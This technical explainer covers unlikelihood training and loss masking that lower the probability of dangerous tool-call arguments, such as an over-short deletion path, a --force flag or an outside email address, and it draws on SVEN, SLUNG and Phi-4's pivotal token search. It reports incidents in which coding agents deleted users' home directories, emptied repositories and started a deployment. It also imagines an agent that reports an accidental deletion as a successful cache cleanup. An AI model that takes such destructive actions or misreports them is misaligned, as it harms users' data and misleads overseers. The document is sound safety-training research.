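# Unlikelihood training and loss masking for dangerous tool-call arguments

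## Tool calls, tokens and training losses

Unlikelihood training teaches a language model to make chosen pieces of text less probable. Loss masking restricts the training signal to chosen pieces of text. AI agents are language models that act by writing commands for other programs to run. Often a destructive command differs from a routine one only in one short item, such as a file path or an email address. Together, the two methods could in principle make the dangerous item less probable while changing little else.

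### How an agent writes a tool call

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. An agent also acts by producing tokens. Its developers describe the available tools to it, such as a deletion function or an email client, and set a fixed format for using them. When the model writes text in that format, a surrounding program reads the text and carries out the action. This text is a tool call, and the values it passes to the tool are its arguments. *SafeToolBench* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes a call as a function's name followed by pairs of parameter and value, so a deletion looks like `delete(path="/srv/app/cache")`. Other systems use different brackets and labels around the same content.

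A tool call starts with the tool's name, so the model has already selected a deletion tool when it begins generating the path. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a shield that changes an agent's token probabilities at runtime. The shield treats a tool's name as unsafe only if every call to that tool would be unsafe. A deletion tool rarely meets that condition, since the danger usually lies in the argument value that follows. The shield uses the call format to locate each value's tokens and doesn't change text outside tool calls. It involves no training, but a training loss can target the same tokens.

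### Three pairs of calls

Three examples will serve throughout. Each sets a safe call beside a harmful one that resembles it closely.

| Action | Safe call | Harmful call | Effect of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | `delete(path="/srv/app/cache")` | `delete(path="/srv/app")` | The path stops one folder too early, and the whole application goes |
| Git push | `git push origin main` | `git push origin main --force` | The added flag lets the upload overwrite colleagues' work on the server |
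| Email | `send_email(to="dana@firm.example")` | `send_email(to="accounts@outside.example")` | The message goes to an outside address that the agent copied from a document |

Git is a program that records successive versions of code, and a push uploads the latest ones to a shared copy. The harmful strings are harmful only in some contexts. A user may want to retire `/srv/app`, programmers routinely force a push to a private branch, and most outside addresses belong to customers or suppliers. In these pairs, the user has asked the agent to clear a cache, publish a fix or send a report to Dana. Xia and colleagues similarly note that the risk of a messaging tool depends on the data that the user wants to send. In one of their test requests, the user asks an agent to download a medical report and send it to a group of colleagues.

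Karakun (2026) published a developer's account of a real case similar to the git pair. A coding agent amended a commit (a saved version) and pushed it with `--force-with-lease`, a more careful variant of the flag, and git rejected the push because the agent's information about the server was out of date. The developer also describes an earlier accident in which the agent imported a module, reverted a commit, committed the result and pushed it. Each command looked ordinary, but together they emptied two repositories and started a production deployment. In a case like that, there are no dangerous argument tokens to penalize, because the harm came from the sequence of commands and the state of the repositories.

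### A deletion in July 2026

Many accidents do result from a wrong path. In July 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported that the model GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. According to Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex, the user had most often given the agent full access without a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can touch (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model then tried to redefine `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary directory, but mistakenly deleted `$HOME` itself.

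The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* describes a cleanup task that the investor Matt Shumer gave an AI agent on his Mac. A sub-agent reportedly expanded `$HOME` to the wrong folder and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`, which deletes that folder and everything in it without confirmation. Shumer stopped the process after it had removed most of his files. The same command would have been routine cleanup if the path had been a temporary folder.

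An accident from December 2025 shows even more clearly how a single argument can make a command dangerous. Willison (2025) quotes the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` from a session with Anthropic's Claude Code. The first three paths are project folders, but the last two characters, `~/`, refer to the user's entire home directory. *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 public reports of agents misusing filesystems, across 13 agent frameworks.

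### From logits to a training loss

Before each token, the model computes a logit, or raw score, for every entry in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_i is the logit of token i. Suppose an agent has written `delete(path="/srv/app` and only three continuations have any real chance: `/cache` with a logit of 3, the closing quotation mark with a logit of 1, and `/logs` with a logit of 0. (Real tokenisers may cut the text elsewhere.) The exponentials are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, which gives probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. The closing quotation mark ends the path at `/srv/app`. An agent that samples from these probabilities would therefore delete the whole application about one time in nine.

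The ordinary training loss is the negative log-likelihood, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next in the training text. With natural logarithms it is 0.17 for `/cache` in this example and 2.17 for the quotation mark. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its logits, so as to reduce the loss. The direction of the push on each logit follows from the derivative:

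∂(−log p_y) / ∂z_i = p_i − 1 if i is the recorded token y, and p_i otherwise

If the record continues with `/cache`, a training step pushes the logit of `/cache` up with strength 0.16 and pushes the logits of the quotation mark and `/logs` down with strengths 0.11 and 0.04. Ordinary training on the safe call therefore already works against the harmful one. The downward push on each token depends only on its probability, so it weakens as the harmful token becomes less likely. An explicit penalty is useful only if it adds to this effect.

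In such training, known as teacher forcing, the text before each token comes from the record, not from the model's own output. The model predicts what follows `/srv/app` in the recorded call even if it would have written something different ten tokens earlier. This lets a trainer compute the loss at every position of a transcript in one pass, and measure and change the probability of any text, including a call that the model would almost never write. However, a falling loss is a poor guide to behaviour. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's account of training runs that broke, advises checking what the model generates freely, since the loss can fall smoothly while the model learns the wrong thing.

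### What a loss mask does

A loss mask is a list of numbers, one for each token of a transcript, that determines which tokens a given loss applies to. If ℓ_t is the loss at token t and m_t is the mask's entry there, the masked loss is

L = Σ_t m_t ℓ_t / Σ_t m_t

When the mask contains only zeros and ones, the masked loss is the average loss over the tokens marked one. Fractional entries and entries above one act as weights. Some trainers divide by the number of all tokens rather than the number of marked ones, which makes the gradient smaller when the mask keeps only a few tokens.

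Agent training already depends on such masks, because a transcript mixes the model's writing with text from other sources. Verma assigns a one to the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answers, and a zero to user prompts, tool results and retrieved pages. A model trained on tool results learns to invent them, so it may write a plausible web page or confirmation screen instead of calling the tool and reading the real result. The mask for a harmful argument works the same way but covers fewer tokens. It can be used with a second mask, so that one loss raises the probability of some tokens while another lowers the probability of a few others.

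An attention mask controls which tokens the model can read when it makes a prediction. A zero in it hides a token, whereas a token with a zero in the loss mask stays visible as context. If the loss mask for the harmful deletion keeps only the closing quotation mark, the loss applies to that one prediction, but the model still reads the user's request to clear the cache and everything up to `/srv/app` before making it. If an attention mask hid the request as well, the model could not learn when the shorter path is wrong.

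A token's probability can change even if its loss mask value is zero, because all of a model's predictions come from the same weights. An update that lowers one token's probability can shift many others. The mask controls which tokens contribute to the loss, so the side effects need separate measurement.

### Why a penalty on the whole transcript goes astray

Suppose a trainer penalises every token that the model wrote in a transcript ending in `delete(path="/srv/app")`. The model might have written 2,000 tokens to inspect the disk, find the application's folder, explain its plan and make a well-formed call. The only wrong token is the quotation mark that ends the path too early. The other 1,999 penalties fall on sound reasoning and correct syntax, much of which the model would also need for the safe deletion.

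Verma makes this argument about direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of outputs to favour the chosen one over the rejected one. A failed run is usually mostly correct with one bad step, so pairing whole runs teaches the model to avoid the good steps along with the bad. Verma says this lowers the success rate by about 6.5%, a figure taken from other work. Verma's remedy is to find two attempts that reached the same web page and then diverged, and to pair only the actions at that point. In one example, the rejected action sets a priority field to Low where the task called for High. This pair already compares two argument values, although the loss still covers every token of the rejected action.

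Results for whole transcripts are consistent with the worry. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, applied DPO to complete transcripts from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools, most of them legitimate requests that carry some risk. Training for safety made the four models much safer, but across all training configurations, helpfulness fell roughly linearly as safety rose (R² = 0.77). Training for both at once gave a result on the same line, even though the data contained transcripts that scored well on both. Penalties on harmless steps could cause this trade-off, but so could the models learning to be more cautious in general. Plaut did not train a model with a narrower penalty, which might have distinguished the two explanations.

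### Why the harmful call must be in the data

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own transcripts and training rewards or penalises them, so training can act only on what the model writes. If an agent chooses the harmful path once in 10,000 deletions, 1,000 sampled transcripts with one deletion each have roughly a 10% chance of containing it at least once. At the same rate, users would lose about a hundred applications across a million deletions. Real rates are hard to find. OpenAI called the `$HOME` deletions extremely rare, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. In its safety report on the model, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, though absolute rates remained low.

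One approach is to expose the model to the dangerous situation more often during training. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) notes that harmless-sounding requests such as "clean the folder" can involve `rm -rf` or a forced push, and that Codex models attempted destructive actions more often when they encountered user edits. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.2-Codex with a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place. The new model scored 0.76 for avoiding destructive actions, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex and 0.75 for its immediate predecessor, so the most recent gain was small.

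The alternative is to write the harmful call into the training data, which teacher forcing makes possible. To test whether agents recover from errors, *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) cuts recorded tool-call transcripts short and appends a synthetic faulty step, sometimes one with a wrong parameter value. A trainer could use the same method to replace `/srv/app/cache` with `/srv/app` and penalize the difference. Other models can also supply the bad examples. Plaut collected 3,888 transcripts from 27 models.

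However, sampling alone may produce many harmful calls from some open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). All 19 that Plaut inspected tended to act at the first opportunity instead of gathering information, and they scored poorly on safety.

### The available evidence

No published experiment appears to have applied an unlikelihood loss to exactly the argument tokens that make a tool call harmful. The evidence comes from related work on insecure function arguments in generated code, toxic text, agent training that masks out errors, and reinforcement learning for tool use. Applying the findings about code and toxic text to tool calls is an inference.

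*Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) provides related evidence from tool calls. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes transcripts and a teacher model gives feedback on each token, which may raise or lower that token's probability. In one experiment, the researchers removed all the feedback that lowered probabilities and kept the rest. The student still learned the task it trained on, but it began to invent tools on τ², a separate tool-use benchmark. After 20 training updates, 7,531 of its 8,573 well-formed calls used tool names that were not on the list it had received, and such calls appeared in 726 of 800 transcripts. In this experiment, raising the probability of good tokens evidently did not substitute for lowering the probability of bad ones. However, the bad tokens were tool names, and the researchers removed the lowering feedback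 everywhere at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much a penalty on a single dangerous value would achieve.

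## Choosing which tokens to penalise

The mask for a harmful call can cover the whole call, one argument or a single token. A wide mask also penalises tokens that the agent needs for safe calls, but a narrow one can miss the token that makes the call harmful.

In *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of tokens can matter. They trained Llama 3 8B on tool-use transcripts, sorted the tokens into reasoning and boilerplate, and gave more weight to whichever group had the higher loss. When they sorted with regular expressions (hand-written text patterns), the model averaged 49.6 on four tool-use benchmarks, below the 52.5 it reached without sorting. When they sorted with an automatic classifier, SHAD, it averaged 59.3. SHAD fine-tunes a copy of the model on a few transcripts whose answers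 no longer match their questions, then classifies as boilerplate any token that the copy predicts better than before. The weighting rule was the same in both runs, so the gap of nearly ten points came from the sorting. The experiment used only the ordinary loss, and a penalty on badly chosen tokens could do more or less harm than bad sorting did here.

### Marking the whole value

The simplest way to build the mask is to parse the call. For `delete(path="/srv/app")`, the parser returns the positions of the first and last characters of the value `/srv/app`, and the trainer marks every token that overlaps that span. This mask is finer than common practice. *AgentTune* (2026), a training framework for tool-using agents, assigns one weight to each message: zero for tool results, one for reasoning and final text, and two for tool calls, so every bracket and quotation mark in a call counts as much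 as the path.

Marking the whole value penalises `/srv` and `/app`, which also begin the safe path `/srv/app/cache`, so the penalty makes the safe call less likely too. The problem is worse in the many coding agents that have a single shell tool for running any command. The parser treats `git push origin main --force` as one value, so the mask covers the routine push as well as the flag. To penalise only the flag, the trainer would need a second parser that understands shell commands.

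### Comparing a harmful call with a safe one

A safe counterpart lets the trainer remove the shared text from the mask. He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, did this for insecure programs with a method called SVEN. Their data came from security fixes on GitHub, about 1,600 programs in before-and-after pairs, and they reasoned that only the edited code decides whether a program is secure. They considered three masks:

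- The program mask marks every token.
- The line mask marks all tokens on the lines that the fix changed.
- The character mask marks only tokens containing characters that the fix added or removed.

In one of He and Vechev's pairs, the insecure version of a web function has the line `content = await self.content`, which can pass a stranger's malicious script on to a web page. The fix changes it to `content = markupsafe.escape(await self.content)`, which makes the script harmless. The character mask marks the call to `markupsafe.escape` and its brackets in the secure version, but marks nothing in the insecure version because the fix only added text. They therefore used character masks for secure programs and line masks for insecure ones. In an early version of the work, they tested this mixture on a model with 350 million parameters, and it beat each of the three masks used for both secure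 and insecure programs.

SVEN leaves the language model's weights alone. It trains two short sequences of vectors, called prefixes, one for secure code and one for vulnerable code, and puts one of them in front of the model's input. Three losses shape the prefixes. With m_t as the mask, c as the prefix that matches the program and c′ as the opposite prefix, the two losses on changed tokens are

L_LM = −Σ_t m_t log P(x_t | x_<t, c)

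L_CT = −Σ_t m_t log [ P(x_t | x_<t, c) / (P(x_t | x_<t, c) + P(x_t | x_<t, c′)) ]

L_LM is the ordinary language-modelling loss. L_CT compares the same token's probability under the two prefixes. On an insecure program, L_CT falls when the secure prefix makes the changed tokens less likely, so it partly penalises them. A third loss keeps the model close to its original behaviour on the unchanged tokens.

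With the secure prefix, a CodeGen model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote secure code 92.3% of the time, up from 59.1% without SVEN. With the vulnerable prefix, the rate fell to 36.8%. Scores on HumanEval, a test of whether generated programs work, stayed close to the original. SafeCoder, a later method, puts an unlikelihood loss on changed tokens of this kind. Neither method was designed for tool calls, but the masks carry over easily:

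| Harmful call | Whole value | Characters missing from the safe call | First differing token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `delete(path="/srv/app")` | `/srv/app` | None | The closing quotation mark |
| `git push origin main --force` | The whole command, if a shell tool runs it | `--force` | `--` or `--force`, depending on the tokeniser |
| `send_email(to="accounts@outside.example")` | The whole address | Most of `accounts` and `outside` | `accounts`, or its first fragment |

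A difference between two calls doesn't always matter, though. In *TL-Training*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024) examined the errors of two tool-using models on a benchmark with one standard answer per task. When the models chose the right tool and parameters but filled in a non-standard value, that value was a synonym of the standard one in 74% of cases for ToolLLaMA and 95% for NexusRaven. Penalising every such value would mostly have penalised acceptable ones. Each pair of calls therefore needs a separate check that the one treated as harmful really is harmful.

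### Marking only the first differing token

A model generates tokens in order, so the probability of a value is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Suppose an agent starts the recipient's address with `accounts` 10% of the time and then copies the rest of the outside address 98% of the time, giving the harmful address a probability of 9.8%. If training cuts the probability of `accounts` to 1%, the probability of the whole address falls to about 1%, even if nothing else changes. Penalising `@outside.example` would also make the harmful address less likely, but it would discourage the agent from correctly finishing an address it has started, which it must do for every legitimate customer.

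The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a Microsoft language model, makes a related argument about training on pairs of answers. Once two answers have diverged substantially, comparing their token probabilities means little, so the training signal should come from the first tokens after they diverge.

Ye, Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in tool names. When ToolLLaMA picked the wrong tool, its choice differed from the correct name at the first token in 53% of cases. In the other 47% the two names shared a beginning and split later. For NexusRaven the figures were 65% and 35%. The researchers then replaced the first wrong token by hand, and the models could go on to produce the correct name. Their method, TL-Training, therefore treats two kinds of token as key: the first token of a tool's name, and any later token that follows a beginning shared with another tool's name.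 Each key token gets the weight

w = clip(N_other / N_key, 1, w_max)

where N_key and N_other count the key tokens and the remaining tokens of the name, and clip keeps the ratio between 1 and a chosen maximum. A name of six tokens, two of them key, gives those two a weight of 2. TL-Training uses these weights to raise the probability of correct names. Their use for lowering the probability of harmful values is an inference, but the same reasoning about shared beginnings applies to paths and flags.

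The right token to penalise depends on the full set of acceptable alternatives, which a single safe counterpart may not represent. Take the `--force` flag. If the tokeniser splits off the two dashes, the first differing token is `--`, and penalising it discourages every flag, including harmless ones such as `--tags`. The mask should move on to `force`, but the more careful flag `--force-with-lease` shares that token. To allow the careful flag and forbid the plain one, the trainer has to use the token after `force`, which is a hyphen in the careful flag and the end of the command in the plain one.

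In the email pair, the first differing token is `accounts`, but the harm comes from the domain, and `accounts@firm.example` might be a colleague's legitimate address. Penalising `outside` would target the domain, but it would teach the model what to write after it has already chosen the wrong name. A trainer can avoid both problems by using `dana@outside.example` as the harmful example, so that the first differing token is also the source of the harm.

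The first token is also an imperfect guide to which calls are at risk. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) compares ways to predict wrong tool choices before the model writes anything. One uses the gap in probability between the first tokens of the top two candidate tools. Another uses the model's internal activations and measures how much closer they are to one tool than to the next. The activation measure ranked errors better on three of the four models, with a score between 0.61 and 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. Each model made only 13 to 61 errors, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a trainer who looks for risky calls only where the first-token gap is small will miss some.

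### Ranking tokens by their effect on the outcome

Comparison requires a safe counterpart. Pivotal Token Search, from the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, instead measures how much each token changes the chance of success:

1. Take a complete answer and estimate the probability of success at its beginning and end. To do this, let the model write many continuations from each point and check them against a known answer or a set of program tests.
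2. If the probability changes by more than a threshold between the two points, split the text and repeat the procedure on each part.
3. Stop when the change within a part is small or only one token remains. A single token with a large change is pivotal.

The Phi-4 team estimated GPT-4o's chance of solving a mathematics problem after each token of an answer by sampling 529 continuations from that point. The chance started at 31%, rose sharply after the word "negative", and later fell after the token "(a". Many other tokens had low probabilities but almost no effect on success, so a trainer can't find the pivotal tokens by looking for low-probability ones.

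The Phi-4 team turned these tokens into training pairs for direct preference optimization. Each pair contrasts two single tokens that follow the same text, one that raises the chance of success and one that lowers it. A first round of training on about 250,000 pairs raised the model's score from 47.3 to 53.6 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and from 77.1 to 80.5 on the MATH benchmark. Training only on pairs of complete answers, with more than three times as many pairs, reached 52.4 and 77.6. The single-token round lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 66.2 to 63.0. The two sets of pairs also used different questions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the mask.

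For tool calls, the check could run the command in a sandbox and then test whether the application folder still exists. In the deletion example, the folder has about an 89% chance of surviving when the agent has written `/srv/app` but hasn't yet closed the path. A closing quotation mark lowers that chance to zero, while `/cache` raises it to 100%. With a threshold of 0.2, the search flags the quotation mark but not `/cache`.

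The Phi-4 team kept only questions that the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time, because pivotal tokens are rare on very easy or very hard ones. A deletion that goes wrong once in 10,000 attempts falls far outside that range, but a trainer can still test it by inserting the harmful token and sampling what follows. Since the parser already gives the position of the value, the test needs to cover only a few tokens.

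The search may also find that the decisive token isn't in the call. Many pivotal tokens in the Phi-4 examples lead the model towards a method it handles less well, without being mistakes themselves. An agent might write in its reasoning that "the cache is in `/srv/app`" and then copy the path into a delete command. By the time it reaches the argument, the harmful ending is nearly certain. Ye, Zhang and colleagues note that the action and its inputs in their transcripts often come straight from the preceding reasoning, and could therefore count as non-reasoning tokens. Penalising the argument here trains the model to contradict its own plan. This may still prevent the deletion, but it leaves the mistaken belief about the folder in place.

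*SafeLLM* (2025) describes a cheaper ranking for harmful text. It deletes each token in turn, scores the toxicity of the remaining text and ranks tokens by how much the score falls:

Δ(w_i) = f(X) − f(X without w_i)

Choosing tokens by checking whether removing them makes the call safe would work well on the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, where removing `~/` eliminates the danger to the home directory. It fails on `delete(path="/srv/app")`, because removing the closing quotation mark makes the call invalid, and removing `/app` makes it point to an even larger folder, `/srv`.

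Some methods learn the token weights instead. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (2025) discusses two: SparsePO, which learns sparse masks during preference training, and TIS-DPO, which weights tokens by their importance. Both remove the need to label positions by hand, but their learned weights only estimate a token's effect, whereas Pivotal Token Search measures it directly. Good results don't prove that a mask is right. *TRACE* (2026) suppresses unsafe tokens at selected positions in rejected replies and measures how often attacks succeed over whole conversations, but it does not estimate how well those positions cover the unsafe tokens or how much the suppression affects output elsewhere.

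### A path that ends too early

In the deletion pair, every character of `/srv/app` also occurs in `/srv/app/cache`, so SVEN's character mask would be empty on the harmful call, just as it was for the missing `markupsafe.escape`. A token comparison finds a difference because, after `/app`, the model writes `/cache` in the safe call and the closing quotation mark in the harmful one.

The closing quotation mark often shares a token with other syntax. In an example from Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026), a Qwen2.5 model calls a calculator, and the token after the argument's last character contains the closing quotation mark, two closing braces and a line break. The same token can end any call in this format whose last argument is a string. If the harmful path were the last argument, the penalty would fall on this token, and the model might learn to delay it by adding folders that don't exist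 or by failing to finish the call.

The penalty is usable only if the model learns that it applies to this path in response to this request, so the training data must include contrasting examples. In one useful example, the user wants to retire the application, and the same closing token after the same path gets the ordinary loss. Without this example, a model could reduce its loss just as well by avoiding short paths everywhere.

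### Harm by omission

The command `git clean -fd` deletes files and folders that git doesn't track. With `--dry-run` added, it only lists what it would delete. If the user asked for a preview, the harm comes from the missing flag, and every token in the harmful command also appears in the safe one.

A token comparison again points to the end of the command, where the safe version continues with `--dry-run`. But the flag could also have come earlier, as in `git clean --dry-run -fd`, and in a call with named arguments, `dry_run=true` can appear in any position. The omission becomes final only when the agent closes the call, so penalising any earlier token would punish a command that could still turn out safe. That leaves only the closing token to penalise, and it is even less specific than in the deletion example because nothing in the text just before it is wrong.

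SVEN handled omissions with a character mask on the secure program, which raises the probability of the missing text, and a line mask on the insecure program, which covers the whole line that lacks it. In a tool call, the equivalent of a line is usually the entire command, so the line mask again penalises sound text. The ordinary loss on `--dry-run` in the safe call seems better here, since it also makes the agent less likely to end the command without the flag. He and Vechev's examples include other omissions, such as a missing check that an array index is within bounds, and their secure prefix often led the model to write the check.

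### When the tokens shift

If the tokens change after the trainer builds the mask, the mask no longer lines up with the text. Training software often turns the model's tokens into text to find a tool call, then later turns the conversation back into tokens. Hugging Face explains that this round trip does not always return the original sequence. A model may have written "hello" as two tokens, `he` and `llo`, while the tokeniser encodes it as one. Rewriting the call as structured data can also change its spaces, the order of its arguments or the capital letter in a value such as `False`.

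If the mask marks the 40th token, a closing quotation mark, and re-encoding merges two earlier tokens into one, the quotation mark becomes the 39th token and the penalty applies to the token after it. Even if the trainer recomputes the mask correctly, the penalty can be ineffective, because it lowers the probability of the new token sequence while the sequence that the model tends to write may keep much of its probability.

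Chat templates, which arrange messages into the format a model expects, can also shift token positions. Hugging Face tested 19 of them and found that 18 left the earlier text intact when a tool result followed. Until a one-line change fixed it, the template for Qwen3 inserted an empty reasoning block before the tool call and removed it once the result arrived, which would shift every later token.

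For calls that the model generated itself, Hugging Face's solution is to keep the original tokens instead of re-encoding the text, and to build the loss mask during generation. A harmful call that a trainer has written into a transcript has no original tokens, so the trainer has to encode the finished text once, find the dangerous value by its character positions and decide how to treat tokens that fall only partly within it. Printing the penalised tokens for a few examples is also a useful check, because mask values can have opposite meanings in different libraries, and a trainer who confuses them would penalise everything except the dangerous argument. In *AgentTune*, "true" excludes a token from the loss, whereas in the completion mask of TRL, a widely used training library, it includes the token.

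### What to do with the neutral tokens

After marking the dangerous token, the trainer must still decide how to treat the rest of the harmful call. Applying the ordinary loss to those tokens makes them more likely. Although the syntax is correct and the tool exists, this teaches the model to begin the call that the penalty is meant to prevent.

Penalising only the token that completes a dangerous argument can make dangerous calls more frequent, as an example with invented numbers shows. A user asks why the disk is full, and the right response is to report the large folders and delete nothing. The model begins `delete(path="/srv/app` in 20% of its attempts and closes the path in 11% of those, so it deletes the application 2.2% of the time. Training applies the ordinary loss to the neutral tokens and a penalty to the closing quotation mark. Suppose the model then closes the path half as often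 once it has begun the call, in 5.5% of cases, but begins the call in 60% of its attempts. It now deletes the application 3.3% of the time.

The effect is milder when the safe response is a call with the same beginning, because the model should learn that beginning anyway. The tokens after the penalised one are still a problem, because the ordinary loss on `@outside.example` trains the model to complete the outside address even as the penalty makes it less likely to start one.

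Giving the neutral tokens no loss avoids this, because training then doesn't directly encourage the model to write them. But nothing protects those tokens from the penalty's side effects. SLUNG also withholds the loss from the harmful tokens.

SVEN's third loss supplies that protection. It compares the trained model's whole distribution over the next token with that of the original model:

L_KL = Σ_t (1 − m_t) KL( P(· | x_<t, c) ‖ P(· | x_<t) )

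The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The factor 1 − m_t restricts the loss to unchanged tokens, so it does not oppose the losses on the changed ones. In tool-call training, a reference model would supply the original distribution. The two models agree at the start of training, so the gradient of this loss is zero there, whereas the ordinary loss raises the probability of the recorded tokens from the first step.

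The weight on the KL loss needs tuning. In early tests on the 350-million-parameter model, He and Vechev got the most secure code with a weight of 0.1. Larger weights helped more programs compile but made them less secure. The best weights for the larger models were 0.25 and 0.4. They also caution that similar token probabilities are only an indirect sign that programs still work.

For harmful tool calls, the KL loss on neutral tokens seems the safest of the three treatments, although this is an inference from generated code. This loss preserves the reference model's existing behaviour, including any tendency to start deleting when it should ask. To change that tendency, the trainer needs a separate example in which the agent asks first, with the ordinary loss on the question.

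## Giving harmful arguments no loss at all

Once a trainer has marked the harmful tokens, the mildest option is to set their entries in the loss mask to zero. The usual mask for agent training instead keeps the model's own tool calls in the loss, as Verma recommends, so training on a transcript containing `delete(path="/srv/app")` teaches the model to write that call.

In the earlier example, the model gives the closing quotation mark after `/srv/app` a probability of 11%. The ordinary loss on the harmful call would push that token's logit up with strength 0.89. With a zero in the mask, the loss at this position pushes the logit neither up nor down.

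### Learning from what follows

The masked tokens stay in the context. Suppose an agent tries to delete `/srv/app`, the tool refuses because the application is running, and the agent then writes `delete(path="/srv/app/cache")`. The ordinary loss applies to the corrected call, which the model predicts after reading the wrong path and the refusal. Because that prediction draws on the wrong path, the loss also adjusts how the model processes that path. The model can therefore learn what the path refers to and how to respond after choosing it, without being trained to write it.

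The rest of the transcript still has to be worth imitating. If the tool deletes the application and the recorded agent reports that it cleared the cache, the ordinary loss on that report trains the model to describe the accident as a success.

### SLUNG

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tested this idea on toxic text. Their method, SLUNG, gives each token a label l_i, which is 1 for high-risk tokens and 0 for the rest, and minimises

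L = −Σ_i [ l_i f(x_i | x_<i) + (1 − l_i) log p(x_i | x_<i) ]

The second term is the ordinary loss on low-risk tokens. The function f is zero in the masked variant, while the unlikelihood variant uses f = log(1 − p), which penalises the model for giving a high-risk token a high probability.

The researchers took OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, and ran the last 1,020 steps of its pretraining, about 4 billion tokens. They replaced some of the training documents with about 212 million tokens from Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter for OLMo's training data. They used a classifier's score for each sentence to divide the Reddit text into 97 million harmless tokens, 81 million possibly toxic ones and 34 million definitely toxic ones. All the models in the table except the original trained on the harmless part with the ordinary loss. Perplexity measures how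 badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

| Model | Possibly toxic text | Definitely toxic text | Perplexity on harmless Reddit text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo 1B | Absent | Absent | 18.78 |
| Low-risk baseline | Absent | Absent | 17.19 |
| Toxic baseline | Ordinary loss | Ordinary loss | 17.41 |
| Masked SLUNG | No loss | No loss | 17.14 |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | Ordinary loss | Unlikelihood loss | 17.91 |

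Wang and colleagues measured toxic output by having each model continue 2,000 prompts and scoring the results with an automatic toxicity rater. They measured recognition by training a simple classifier on each model's internal activations to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. The toxic baseline produced the most toxic text. The original model produced the least, but the classifier performed worst on its activations, and training the model on harmless Reddit sentences didn't help. Both SLUNG variants did better than the toxic baseline on recognition while producing less toxic text, and they kept their advantage after instruction tuning.

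Masking didn't prevent toxic output completely. As the researchers increased the toxic Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens in shorter runs, the masked model's output became more toxic, though by much less than the toxic baseline's. The cause may be toxic tokens that the classifier missed, or the ordinary loss on the text around them.

### A habit the model already has

The toxicity experiment mostly tested whether masking stops a model from learning a new behavior, since OLMo's original training data had already been filtered for toxicity. Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment on a behavior OLMo 1B already had. When they asked it about invented authors, 57.5% of its answers contained an author's name, because it copied names from the questions. They then fine-tuned it on correct answers about these authors, with the names labelled as high-risk.

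The model used a name 34.3% of the time after ordinary training on the full answers, 4.1% after training with the names masked, and 1.5% after training with the unlikelihood loss. The masked model still learned about the authors, giving fully correct answers to 20.8% of the questions, compared with 3.5% for the original model and 28.2% after ordinary training.

The drop from 57.5% to 4.1% is surprising because a zero in the mask doesn't directly train the model to avoid a token. Wang and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive to write the names was enough. This is probably because the recorded answers also contain pronouns and openings without a name, and the ordinary loss on these makes names less likely in similar positions. For example, one recorded answer begins with the name Roshni Rahman, but the model trained with the mask began its answer with "She is best known for".

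The agent in the email example similarly tends to copy an outside address from a document. If the training data also include many calls that send a report to the person the user named, masking the outside address may be enough to correct this. If there are no safe calls in similar contexts, training does little to make alternatives to `accounts` more likely, so the probability of `accounts` may stay close to where it started.

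### When the labels are wrong

The unlikelihood variant was the worst of the four newly trained models at predicting harmless Reddit text, although it penalised only 34 million tokens, while the masked variant masked 115 million. On unseen text from OLMo's original corpus, all four models had perplexities of 10.82 or 10.83, so the damage was limited to text that resembled the penalised sentences. Wang and colleagues had also tried penalising possibly toxic sentences, but this made the model slightly worse, so they returned those sentences to the ordinary loss. The masked and unlikelihood variants therefore differ in their labels as well as their loss.

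According to Wang and colleagues, the unlikelihood variant is more sensitive because of false positives, which are harmless tokens labeled high-risk. The classifier scored whole sentences, so common words in a toxic sentence received the same penalty as the insult.

Suppose the model gives `/cache` a probability of 84% after `/srv/app`. If the token is correctly labeled harmless, the ordinary loss pushes its logit up with strength 0.16. If it is wrongly labeled harmful, masking gives no push, so the trainer loses one useful example. The unlikelihood loss would push the logit down with strength 0.84, because its push grows with the token's probability. One wrong label would therefore cancel the push from about five correct ones. Most tokens in a well-formed call have high probabilities, so these mistakes do the most damage to text that the agent needs.

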